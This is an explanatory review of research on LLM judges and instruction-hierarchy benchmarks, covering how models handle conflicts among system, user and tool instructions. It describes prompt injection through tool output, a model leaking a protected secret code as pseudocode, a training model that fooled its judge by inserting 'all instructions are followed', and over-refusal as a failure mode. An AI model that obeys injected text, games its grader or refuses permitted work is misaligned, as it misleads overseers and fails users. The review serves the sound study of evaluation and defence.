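Comparing judges with each other doesn't show which is right. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, recruited people to check 6,011 responses to 842 instructions, and used scripts for the checks that could be automated. Two annotators judged each response independently, and an inspector settled disagreements. The team then tested 22 judge models against these labels.

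The paper reports separate F1 scores for constraints that a response followed and constraints that it violated. For violations, F1 combines the share of real violations that the judge catches with the share of the violations it reports that are real. A judge that scored 68% on both would have an F1 of 0.68. The paper also measures how closely each judge's ranking of several responses to the same instruction matched the ranking from human labels, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

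| Judge | F1, constraints followed | F1, constraints violated | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| New human annotators | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.801 | 0.151 | 0.094 |

The first column makes the judges look better than they are. The responses followed about 75% of the constraints, so a judge that always answered "followed" would have an F1 of about 0.85 on that column and zero on the next. Most of the open models did no better than 0.85 on followed constraints. An evaluation is meant to find violations, and the best judge was noticeably worse at this than people, who were far from perfect themselves.

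The results support using a checklist. When judges compared whole responses without one, GLM-4.6's ranking score fell from 0.422 to 0.270 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 0.395 to 0.288. The difference was largest in cases involving a system message, where GLM-4.6 scored 0.409 with a checklist and 0.189 without. This is probably because a judge without a checklist has to find all the requirements itself, and some of them are in a system message several turns back.

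The judges did best on numbers and format, which a program could often check instead. They did worst, and were furthest behind people, on style and on whether a response suits its situation. This weakens the case for using judges to assess qualities such as tact that code can't check. The problem is more with current judges than with checklists, since people could apply the same criteria more accurately.

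The evidence is mixed. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,486 verdicts and found that three of four judges did better than their own average on style, while all four had trouble with document structure and persona. But Pan's team discarded every criterion on which four judges initially agreed, which would remove many easy format checks. The team also took most of its correct answers from the consensus of other models. If all the models misjudge tone in the same way, this method will count their mistake as correct. Wen's human labels are the better guide here.

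Many replies only partly meet a criterion, so *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) used three labels: yes, partial and no. Human annotators applied them to 653 constraints in responses to 141 instructions. The accuracy of the eleven judge set-ups ranged from 77% to 86%. But the annotators labelled 555 of the constraints "yes", so a judge that always said yes would have been right 85% of the time. Only three set-ups beat that, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so by less than a percentage point. As the opening section showed, the model that always reports its own compliance has the same defect.

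Macro-F1 is more revealing because it averages the F1 scores for the three labels, giving rare labels equal weight. The judges scored between 0.44 and 0.64, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning the highest, while always answering "yes" would score about 0.31. "Partial" was the hardest label, and most judges marked partly satisfied constraints "yes" more often than "partial". A refund reply that drew mostly on the attached policy would probably benefit from this leniency.

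Lee and colleagues also tested whether verdicts stay the same when they should. They ran each judge five times on the same material, with the usual randomness in its output, and counted the constraints on which its verdict changed at least once. They also paraphrased the responses or reordered their sentences, and kept only the versions that people confirmed deserved the same labels. Finally, they changed the layout of the judge's prompt, for example by listing the constraints in a different order.

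| Judge | Changed over five runs | Changed when the response was reworded | Changed when the prompt was rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 2.9% | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 5.2% | 4.0% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 6.6% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 14.7% | 7.3% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.4% | 4.5% | 10.5% |

A judge can be stable without being accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning changed its verdict least over five runs, but its macro-F1 was 0.585, so it repeated many of its mistakes. Turning reasoning on raised macro-F1 for every judge that Lee's team tested both ways, but made Haiku's verdicts much less stable. For several judges, rewording or rearrangement had the most effect on faithfulness, which includes whether a response sticks to a source it was given. The travel company's rule about its refund policy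 is this kind of constraint.

A judge's errors on single criteria also compound when a response must meet every criterion to pass. A judge that wrongly rejects 2% of satisfied criteria, independently, would fail about a third of perfect responses to a prompt with 20 criteria. Gemini scored 40.4% on ComplexConstraints, and errors like this could explain part of its shortfall from a perfect score. A lenient judge would instead raise the score, so nobody can tell from the score alone how far off it is.

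A model under training can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. He et al. rewarded a model when a judge found that it had met every criterion, and the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge into giving undeserved rewards. They added one criterion against such self-praise and another against responses that break off mid-sentence, and report that these solved the problem. A judge can thus treat a model's own claim of compliance as evidence, so its verdict is not always independent of that claim.

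### Making the verdicts more reliable

Models judge compliance more accurately when asked about one criterion at a time. In Pan's experiments, GPT-4.1 got 82.2% of verdicts right when it considered each criterion separately and 70.4% when it graded the whole checklist at once. These figures give equal weight to satisfied and violated criteria, so guessing would score 50%. In both cases the judge explained its reasoning before giving a verdict, which raised accuracy by about seven points compared with giving a verdict alone.

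Asking about each checklist item separately, with reasoning, also made judges agree more. When three judges graded one model's responses using whole checklists and no reasoning, their scores ranged from 55% to 80%. With separate questions and reasoning, they ranged from 62% to 74%. ComplexIF's judges graded each checklist in a single pass, so some of their disagreement may have been avoidable. The drawback of separate questions is that grading one model on ComplexConstraints takes 1,559 calls to the judge, compared with 75 for whole checklists.

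Using several judges helps mainly by showing which verdicts to trust. Pan and colleagues found that when four judges agreed, they matched human labels 96.6% of the time. When they disagreed, a majority vote was right only 69.5% of the time, worse than the 79.9% achieved by the best single judge, OpenAI's o3. The team did better by having o3 and another model, DeepSeek-R1, review the disputed cases after reading the first judges' reasons. Where those two agreed, they were right 85.4% of the time. A company using a panel can sensibly accept the unanimous verdicts and have a person read the rest.

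Asking the same judge repeatedly is a cheaper substitute, but it helps less. When Wen and colleagues took the majority of several verdicts from GLM-4.6, its ranking score rose from 0.422 to 0.484 with five votes and did not improve with more. Training a judge can help more. He and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick on human verdicts, which raised its F1 on individual criteria, measured against human labels, from 0.515 to 0.728. That is about the same as the 0.723 scored by o3-mini, the judge they use for AdvancedIF.

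The simplest improvement is to use judges only for criteria that programs can't check. Xu's team used programs to check 2,044 of its 10,003 criteria, and those verdicts stayed the same whichever model judged the rest. Pan's team suggests checking document structure with rules written in code. In the refund example, a word counter should check the last criterion, and judges should assess the criteria on tact and the attached policy.

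None of these measures helps if the checklist doesn't specify which instruction prevails. Wen's team noticed an unexpected dip in performance on some short conversations with only one or two constraints, and found that the judges had failed to distinguish between the priority of the system message and the user's message. If a company limits replies to 100 words and a customer asks for a long one, a judge can count the words correctly and still fail a reply that keeps to the limit for being too short.

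## Tests of which instruction wins when system, user and tool text conflict

If a travel company limits replies to 100 words, a customer asks for a long one, and the model writes 130, the model may have put the customer's request above the company's rule. Or it may be bad at keeping to a length, in which case it would have written 130 words even if the customer hadn't mentioned length. A word counter fails the reply in both cases, so its result doesn't show which explanation is right.

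To separate the two explanations, a test also needs to measure how often the model follows the instruction when nothing conflicts with it. Suppose one model keeps to the length limit in 80% of replies when customers don't mention length, and in 40% when they ask for longer replies. For a second model, the figures are 42% and 40%. Both score the same under conflict, but the first often drops the limit because customers ask it to, while the second usually can't keep to the limit even when they don't. Training on whose instruction prevails would help the first model and do little for the second.

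### Scores with and without a conflict

Zhang and colleagues prepared three versions of each of the nine tasks in IHEval. The reference version puts all the instructions in one user message. The aligned version spreads the same instructions over messages of different rank, without a conflict. The conflict version adds a lower-ranked instruction that is incompatible with the main one. In the verb-listing task, for example, the reference version puts the request and the passage in one message. The aligned version moves the request to the system message, and the conflict version adds a user request for a Spanish translation.

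The change from reference to aligned measures the effect of layout alone, and the change from aligned to conflict measures the effect of the rival instruction. These are the average scores of four models, out of 100:

| Model | Reference | Aligned | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

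LLaMA scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on the reference version and far lower under conflict, so lack of skill can't explain its conflict score of 14.0. The change in layout lowered LLaMA's score by 13.5 points and the conflict lowered it by another 64.8, compared with 0.9 and 21.0 for GPT-4o. Zhang's team thinks GPT-4o's lead probably comes from OpenAI's training on the hierarchy. All four models date from 2024, so the table is more useful for illustrating the method than for judging current products.

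The averages also obscure large differences between tasks. More than half of LLaMA's drop due to layout came from one task with tool output, where its score fell from 89.0 to 20.3 before any instructions conflicted. Claude's average hardly changed between the first two versions because its scores rose by more than ten points on two security tasks and fell by more than twelve on two formatting tasks. When instructions conflicted, GPT-4o scored 99.7 on a classification task and 38.3 on a text-generation task.

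Some later tests divide the conflict score by the reference score instead of subtracting. By that measure, GPT-4o kept 76% of its performance and LLaMA 15%. A ratio makes it easier to compare tasks of unequal difficulty, but it can also rise simply because the reference score falls. A model that scores 80 without a conflict and 60 with one has a ratio of 75%. If further training lowers the reference score to 60 and leaves the conflict score unchanged, the ratio reaches 100%, although the model handles conflicts no better.

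### When a model prefers one of the two constraints

Suppose the travel company's model answers the French customer in English. It may have followed the company's rule because of its rank, or it may tend to write in English regardless of who asks for which language. Swapping the two constraints distinguishes these explanations. If the model also writes in English when the company demands French and the customer asks for English, rank didn't determine the language. A comparison with conflict-free tasks doesn't distinguish them, because the model can write good English and French when it gets only one instruction.

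*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2024 on 100 everyday writing tasks, combined with six pairs of incompatible constraints, such as English or French, capitals or lowercase, and at least 300 words or fewer than 50. The system message held one constraint, and the user message held the task and the other constraint. Each conflict was also tested with the two constraints swapped. Given a single constraint, the models met it between 75% and 91% of the time. Given two that conflicted, they met the system message's constraint in only 10% to 46% of responses, depending on the model.

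To measure a model's preferences, Geng's team put both constraints in the user's message, where neither outranks the other. If the model satisfies only constraint a in a share R(a) of its responses, and only constraint b in a share R(b), its bias is

(R(a) − R(b)) ÷ (R(a) + R(b))

A model that writes English in 60% of responses, French in 20% and a mixture in the rest has a bias of 0.5 towards English. Many of the measured biases were larger. All six models preferred lowercase to capitals, leaving out certain keywords to including them, and longer replies to shorter ones when the constraint counted sentences. Other preferences varied between models. For example, Qwen strongly favoured fewer than 50 words, while the smaller Llama model favoured more than 300. A developer who required lowercase could therefore conclude that a model respects the system message, while one who required capitals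 could conclude the opposite about the same model.

The models could choose correctly when the prompt stated the ranking. In an earlier version of the paper, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) labelled the constraints "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and told the model to follow the first if they conflicted. Llama 70B then obeyed the right constraint about 76% of the time when this guidance was in the system message and 80% when it was in the user's message. Without the guidance it did so only 14% of the time, so the system role alone had evidently not conveyed the ranking.

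The 2026 version adds an experiment on social authority. A single user message contains all the instructions and attributes the two constraints to sources of unequal authority: a chief executive and an intern, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or a large majority of experts and a minority. Among responses that met exactly one constraint, the table shows how often it was the one from the higher-ranked source.

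| Model | System over user | Executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that social status influences models more than the system role does. Every row fits that conclusion, but the system tests in the first column aren't a fair baseline for the social tests. In the system tests, the lower-ranked constraint always comes last, next to the task, so a model that ignores rank could score well below 50%. The social tests vary both the order of the constraints and who asks for which, so a model that ignored status would score about 50%. Qwen's 54.0% therefore shows very little preference for the executive's constraint, and Claude's 32.4% means that it followed the intern's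 more often. The results for majority opinion are better evidence of social influence, since all three models score well above 50%.

### Putting both instructions in the same channel

A better baseline keeps the two instructions and their order the same and changes only where the first one comes from. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) use this control in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, with 41 pairs of constraints that a program can check. They first measure how often a constraint in the system message wins over one in the user's message. They then put both in the user's message and measure how often the same constraint wins. The difference between the two rates is the effect of the system channel.

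For example, two models might each follow the travel company's language rule in 60% of conflicts. If both instructions come from the customer, with the instruction to write English first, one model writes English 20% of the time and the other 70%. Putting the company's rule in the system prompt therefore raises the first model's compliance by 40 percentage points and lowers the second's by 10.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues found real models of both kinds among the eight they tested, and some for which the channel made almost no difference:

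| Model | Effect of the system channel, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +20 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +2 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −15 |
| Two Llama models | −26 and −29 |

The result for Gemma 3 is a useful check on the method because its chat format has no separate system role and pastes the system text into the user's turn, so the effect should be close to zero. Skill explains little of the variation between models, because every model met at least 94% of the constraints when it faced no rival instruction. Within the Gemma 4 family, the effect grew with model size. All eight models are fairly small and open, though, and the constraints concern things like format, wording and style, so the study doesn't establish that the same models would treat a safety rule the same way.

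A system message written with more authority raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance by 27 points but barely changed Llama 3.1 8B's. When the user's message used manipulative wording, both Llama models followed the system message in at most 2% of cases.

Llama 3.1 8B followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts overall. Balp-Straffon's team tested whether the model's internal activations still showed when the system message would win or lose. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on activations from the last point before the model starts writing. The probe predicted which instruction would win with 97% accuracy on a balanced sample, where guessing gets 50%. A classifier given only the type of constraint, the style of the messages and which constraint was in the system message got 80%, because certain constraints nearly always win. The other 17 points must come from something more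 specific to the prompt. The gap was similar for Qwen2.5 7B and gpt-oss-20b.

A probe can detect a signal that doesn't affect the model's choice, so the team also tested whether changing the activations changed the outcome. For each of four pairs of constraints, they found the direction in Llama's activations that separated the outcomes, and shifted the activations along the average of the four directions. The system message's constraint then won in 53% of coherent responses, up from 13%. The restriction to coherent responses matters because under another setting 98% of the output was repetitive text, some of which still passed the checks. The direction that best separated the outcomes on these four pairs raised compliance only to 16%, so accurate prediction was a poor guide to what would change the model's behaviour.

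It is less clear that the intervention made the model give more weight to an instruction's rank. For two of the four pairs, it worked well when one constraint was in the system message but failed almost completely when the other was. That could happen if the intervention partly favoured particular constraints. *Who is In Charge?*, a follow-up to *Control Illusion*, reports a similar experiment in which steering strengthened whichever instruction the model already seemed more likely to follow, whether it came from the system or the user. Even steering in a random direction increased compliance.

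### Why current scores disagree

Tests of newer models give a much wider range of results. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, five times each. In some conflicts, the user asks for something the system message forbids, and in the rest, a tool returns text containing an instruction the user never gave. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% for Qwen 3 235B to 97.8% for GPT-5.4.

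| Model | System over user | User over tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.3% | 90.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7% | 32.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The models passed 96.6% of the system-rule tasks and 98.3% of the tool tasks in a set of 365 without conflicts, so inability to do the tasks explains little of the shortfall. A company that chose Grok 4.20 for its 92.7% would get much worse results if its product read web pages.

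Models followed some kinds of rule much better than others. When tool output contained instructions to disclose information, they resisted 80% of the time on average, but they resisted only 50% of the time when the instructions were to change the format or language of the reply. The sentence about car hire on the travel company's timetable page is closer to the second kind, since it changes the content of a reply and doesn't trigger a dramatic action. Among system rules, models obeyed a ban on one named tool 90% of the time but a ban on all tools only 53% of the time.

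A model could pass many of the tool conflicts by refusing to do anything. To check whether models did this, McCauley and colleagues had a judge examine 10,000 of the passing responses. It rated 79% as fully completing the user's task and another 17% as substantially completing it, so refusal was not the usual way to pass.

Adding a warning about tool output to the system message raised the average from 63% to 76%, but the gain varied widely between models. Grok 4.20 rose from 31% to 89%, while Nova 2 Lite rose only from 32% to 35%. Telling models to ignore attempts to override a system rule raised compliance with that rule from 78% to 93%. When the message also prescribed the exact refusal to give, the score fell to 85%, and DeepSeek V3.1's fell from 89% to 41%. To pass, a response then had to follow the original rule and use the prescribed refusal, so the lower scores don't show that models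 broke the original rule more often.

*Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (Moon, Hwang and Jung, 2026) tested 13 models on conflicting instructions in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Chinese. Its benchmark, XIH-Bench, measures how much of its performance a model keeps by dividing its score on each conflict by its score on the same task without the conflicting instruction. When the system message was in English and the user's conflicting instruction was in French, as in the travel company's case, models kept 49% of their performance on average. With the languages reversed, they kept 43%. GPT-5 kept over 95% in every language, but most other models had the most trouble ignoring a lower-ranked instruction when it was in English. Models scored three points higher on average when the conflicting instructions were in different languages than when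 they were in the same one, perhaps because the change of language helps a model tell the sources apart.

XIH-Bench and IH-Benchmark give opposite results on which conflicts are harder. In XIH-Bench, models kept 45% of their performance when a user contradicted the system message and 61% when tool output contradicted the user. In IH-Benchmark, models did worse on conflicts with tool output than on conflicts with users. Part of the reason may be that many of its tool texts are disguised as something other than tool output or tell the model to set its task aside. Compliance fell from 75% with the plainest presentation to 64% with the most elaborate. But even 75% is below the average for conflicts with users, so presentation can't be the whole explanation.

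The choice of models doesn't fully explain the difference either, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 91% on both halves of IH-Benchmark but kept only about 61% of its performance on XIH-Bench. The tasks also differ. A typical system rule in IH-Benchmark restricts how the model may respond, such as by banning a word, and the model passes if it follows the rule. In one part of XIH-Bench, the system message is an instruction to translate a passage, and the user message is a question about that passage. The model must translate and leave the question unanswered, which goes against a strong habit of answering questions. Neither result supports a general claim that users or tools are the greater danger.

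Models score even lower on ManyIH-Bench, from Zhang and colleagues' Many-Tier paper, but for different reasons. The benchmark puts all the conflicting instructions in a single message and tags each with a numeric rank. Each of the 427 coding tasks has twelve style instructions, such as conflicting rules about indentation, and an average of six prevail. A response passes only if the code works and follows every prevailing instruction. The other 426 tasks average nearly 13 instructions that the model must follow and between six and seven that it must ignore.

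The best models scored below 50%, but scoring was all-or-nothing, so they could have followed the prevailing instruction in well over half of the conflicts. A model that handled each prevailing instruction correctly 86% of the time, independently, would satisfy all six in only 40% of the coding tasks. In a further experiment, Zhang's team isolated the effect of rank by adding more ranks while keeping the number of prevailing style instructions constant, and accuracy still fell steadily. Accuracy also dropped by more than eight points for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 when only the format of the rank tags changed.

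The low scores on ManyIH-Bench are therefore compatible with GPT-5.4's 97.8% on IH-Benchmark. A model can reliably put a system message above a web page and still missort a dozen numbered instructions. The travel company needs the first ability, while a company whose agents take instructions from configuration files, managers and other agents needs both.

| Test | Comparison | Question it can answer |
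|---|---|---|
| IHEval | Same task in one message, then in several without a conflict | How much does a model lose to layout, and how much to conflict? |
| *Control Illusion* | Each pair of constraints in both directions | Does a preference for one constraint outweigh rank? |
| *How Language Models Choose Sides* | Both constraints in the user's message | Does the system channel add any authority? |
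| IH-Benchmark | Separate tasks without a conflict | Which kinds of rule does a model keep, and against which source? |
| XIH-Bench | Same task without the rival instruction | Does the language of an instruction change the outcome? |
| ManyIH-Bench | More ranks, same number of prevailing style instructions | Can a model apply many explicit ranks at once? |

### Finding the step that fails

These tests grade only the final response, so they show that the wrong instruction won but not how. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* divides the process into three steps and uses the model's written reasoning to find the first that failed. Suppose the travel company's model replies in French. If its reasoning never mentions the company's English rule, the model failed to identify the instruction. If the model mentions both instructions and decides to follow the customer's, it failed to resolve the conflict.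 If it decides to write in English but then writes in French, it failed to carry out its decision.

The procedure starts with an IHEval conflict in which it is known which instruction should prevail. A program grades the response. For each failure, a language model reads the conflicting instructions, the reasoning and the response, and judges whether the tested model identified the relevant instructions in its reasoning and ranked them correctly. To make the relevant instructions harder to identify, some versions insert four or eight harmless exchanges between the system message and the conflicting request.

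Longer conversations generally led to more failures, and the cause changed as well. With no added exchanges, most of Qwen3.6-35B's failures on formatting rules came from ranking the instructions wrongly. With eight, it more often lost track of the system's rule. On security tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to reach the right decision but not carry it out. In one example of this kind of failure, the system message contained a secret code and prohibited revealing it, and a user asked for the system's instructions as pseudocode. The model wrote in its reasoning that the code must not appear, then included it in the pseudocode.

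These failures need different fixes. Repeating the system's rule late in a conversation might help a model that has lost track of it, but not one that remembers the rule and ranks it wrongly. Telling them apart depends on the model's written reasoning, which the paper treats as evidence of what the model did, not as an infallible record. A model could take account of an instruction without writing it down.

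A smaller experiment closely resembles the travel company's situation. The system message tells Gemma 4 31B to respond only in English, and after some unrelated conversation the user asks it to rewrite its last response in French. The model stayed in English 62% of the time after one intervening exchange and never after eight. Yet when researchers asked it whether the request conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, or whether its French response had broken one, it was almost always right. Every request in this experiment was a conflict, so a model that always reported one would also have answered the first question correctly every time. But in separate tests with compatible requests, monitors built on such questions did negligible harm to ordinary performance.

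The more thorough of these monitors has the model check its draft for violations and rewrite it if it finds any. This reduced failures on formatting rules by 81% to 99% in three models, but made the typical response time 48% longer on compatible requests. The monitor worked less well when an attacker adapted to the model, often because it accepted drafts that broke the rule.

### Training on conflicts

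*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a training set from OpenAI, uses easy tasks so that a model loses reward for mishandling a conflict between instructions and not for being unable to do the work. Typical rules require the reply to contain the word "kiwi" or to avoid emoji.

Each task has a fixed higher-ranked instruction, a short grading program, and a blank space for a lower-ranked message. During training, a second model fills the space with text designed to make the first model break the instruction, then revises the text based on whether it worked. The grading program checks only whether the first model followed the higher-ranked instruction, so it remains valid whatever the second model writes, and training needs no judge.

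The paper defines correct behaviour with a procedure that starts with all possible responses and goes through the ranks from the top. At each rank, the procedure keeps only the responses that satisfy the new constraints. If none would be left, it ignores those constraints and moves to the next rank. In the travel example, the company's rules leave only short English replies, and none of these satisfies a customer who wants a long reply in French. If the procedure treated the customer's whole message as one constraint, it would also discard the question about trains. It has to treat each instruction separately to produce the reply the company wants.

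A model could score high on many of these tasks by refusing everything. OpenAI therefore added harmless requests that look forbidden, such as asking for a password that the system message describes as not confidential, and counted a refusal as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left these requests out of training, the model's average score on conflicts rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, so this version would have looked better on a test made up only of conflicts. But its score on avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on safety-related requests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

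Training on the full set of tasks raised GPT-5 Mini's average across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Many of these tests differ from the training tasks and rely on model judges, so the improvement extends beyond rules that a script can check. Paid testers who could keep revising their attempts succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. However, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of user preference also fell. Its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%.

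Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, point out that the conflicts in IH-Challenge always involve a constraint on how to do a task, never two incompatible tasks. They built 9,544 examples of the missing type, in which each message asks the model to process the other. The system message might say to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the user's message says to swap the capitals and lowercase letters in the system message. Two short programs produce the right and wrong answers, so these examples need no judge either.

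The training tasks don't resemble real chatbot use, but the training carried over to more realistic conflicts. Across four benchmarks, including IHEval, IH-Benchmark and XIH-Bench, the average ratio of conflict score to reference score rose by 34 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19 points for Gemma 4 12B. Average performance on tasks without a conflict changed by less than two points, so lower reference scores don't explain the gain.

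When Chen and colleagues combined their examples with an existing training set, the ratio went above 100% in a few cases, meaning the model did better with a conflict than without one. They regard this as over-defence and suggest adding conflict-free examples to the training data, much as OpenAI did to discourage needless refusals.

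## What counts as compliance when instructions are ambiguous

Tests of the instruction hierarchy rely on conflicts where the right outcome is known, such as replying in English to the customer who asks for French. If the company had asked for "brief" replies instead of setting a limit of 100 words, a program couldn't grade a 130-word reply until somebody chose a word limit. A judge could grade it without one, but another judge might disagree, and the instruction doesn't settle which is right.

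One approach is to remove vagueness before the test begins, as grading by code requires. For *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of contradictory instructions, annotators revised any pair that might not truly conflict, such as "150–200 words" and "must be brief". This makes a cleaner test, but its instructions are clearer than many real ones. The other approach is to let a judge interpret the instruction, which works only if competent judges would mostly agree.

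Instructions can be ambiguous in at least four ways:

| Kind of ambiguity | Example | What graders could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | The company asks for brief replies and the model writes 130 words | Where "brief" ends |
| Conflict between equals | A customer asks for every train on Friday and for no more than three trains | Which request matters more |
| Possible exception | The company requires English, and a customer asks how to say "Is this seat free?" in French | Whether the rule allows a quoted phrase |
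| Unforeseen case | A customer writes that the passenger beside them has collapsed | Whether rules about trains and refunds apply at all |

Asking the customer a question helps with only some of these ambiguities, because the person who could settle the matter differs from row to row. Only the company knows what it meant by "brief". The customer can say whether the full list or the limit of three matters more. The company could say whether its English rule allows a French phrase, but it isn't in the conversation, and the customer has no authority to decide for it. Perhaps nobody at the company has ever thought about the case of the collapsed passenger.

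### Scoring a clarifying question

In IHEval, the code-graded benchmark of ranked conflicts, a response scores poorly if it asks which instruction to follow or carries out both. Zhang and colleagues defend this by arguing that developers serve the public and need their commands to come first, whereas a clarifying question gives the user's instruction equal standing. They add that carrying out both instructions can be unsafe. A translation bot that answers a question about an election may introduce bias, and a shop may not want its bot to discuss competitors. Such responses are also harder to grade by program. Finally, they argue that GPT-4o's high scores show that their criteria match industry practice. They accept a short explanation, such as a bot's remark that it can only translate, which a loose score like IFEval's allows.

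The argument from authority is sound for IHEval's own conflicts, where rank decides which instruction to follow and the model has nothing to ask. It doesn't apply to a customer who has made two incompatible requests, because asking which one matters more doesn't weaken the company's authority. A response isn't bad just because it is hard to grade. GPT-4o's scores are also weak support, since Zhang's team itself attributes them to OpenAI's training, which used much the same definition of correct behaviour.

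The rule for scoring requests for clarification probably made little difference to the results of the models that IHEval tested. In tasks where the user and the developer asked for different work, the models followed only the user in 61% of errors and carried out both instructions in 9%. They followed neither in 1%, which would presumably include most requests for clarification. The rule would matter much more for a model that often asks for clarification.

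Suppose ten customers write on a Wednesday to ask for trains to Geneva "next Friday". Some mean the Friday two days away, and others mean the one a week later. One model asks three of the customers which Friday they mean and guesses for the other seven, getting five right and two wrong. A second model never asks, and guesses right six times out of ten.

| A clarifying question counts as | Model that sometimes asks | Model that never asks |
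|---|---|---|
| A failure | 50% | 60% |
| A success | 80% | 60% |
| Nothing (left out) | 71% | 60% |

The ranking changes across the rows even though the responses are the same. Leaving the questions out isn't neutral, because a model that answered one easy request and asked about the other nine would score 100%. If questions count as successes, a model can score 100% without ever giving a train time.

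In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a reversal like this in real results. They adapted 48 tasks for software agents from two existing benchmarks. Each task had one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. For example, a request to count the lines in a file became a request for a suitable summary when the goal was ambiguous, and only named the file when the goal was missing. They ran five models in four harnesses (the software that supplies an agent with context and tools), for 20,160 runs in total, and did not answer any questions the agents asked.

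On this basis, agents succeeded in 25.0% of runs with an ambiguous goal and 12.5% of runs with a missing one. Huang's team then replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the same system's average success on the complete version of the task. Success rose to 31.6% for ambiguous goals and 36.6% for missing ones, reversing their order. The second calculation is probably generous because it assumes the user's answer would supply everything the agent lacked.

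When the researchers removed the constraints, agents completed 77.5% of tasks but had a success rate of zero. The grader still enforced the original restrictions, including bans the agents could no longer read. The result is a useful warning to users who leave rules unstated, but it is a poor measure of how well agents follow instructions, because the request no longer contained the relevant ones. Asking questions would not have helped the agents much either, since their estimated success rate with answers was only 3.2%.

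### Written rules that leave the answer open

A company could try to prevent such disputes by writing longer rules. AI developers have done this for their own models, and two 2025 studies tested how well those rules work as a grading standard.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) took 118 statements from rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used GPT-4.1 to write 20 test prompts for each. The team tested 16 models on these 2,360 prompts. Their main measure, three-way consistency, is how often a company's model follows the company's own rules, as judged by another copy of that model. The score was 81.6% for Anthropic, 75.9% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. The team chose prompts that would produce a mixture of good and bad responses, so these scores don't show how often the models follow the rules in everyday use.

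Most models scored poorly on OpenAI's statement about preventing imminent harm, which requires an assistant to try to prevent harm but also to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. In their explanations, the judges said they failed responses for describing how to perform CPR, which could save a life. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the judges applied the statement literally and missed its intent, and that it needs better wording. A low score can therefore come from the model, the judge or the rule, and the score alone doesn't show which. A more specific statement, that refusals should usually be one sentence long, was much easier to grade.

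In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests that published rules don't settle. They randomly paired 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then had models write requests that set the two values in a pair against each other. This produced over 300,000 varied requests. Twelve models answered them, and another model rated how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. The researchers used the spread of these ratings to measure how much the models disagreed.

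The team then had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. By majority vote of the graders, all five answers failed in 9.7% of cases where the five models disagreed strongly, and in 0.7% of cases where they disagreed little. If five models try different approaches and all fail, it may be impossible to follow all the rules. But difficult requests could also cause both disagreement and genuine violations, so the figures alone don't prove that the rules are at fault. The team's examples are more convincing. For instance, when somebody asks for risky information that has a legitimate research use, answering may break a safety rule, while refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions.

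The graders often disagreed. Across 5,000 responses, Claude found a problem in 48.1%, Gemini in 36.5% and o3 in 35.5%. Pairs of graders agreed on 68% to 77% of responses, compared with slightly over half expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two graders, was 0.42.

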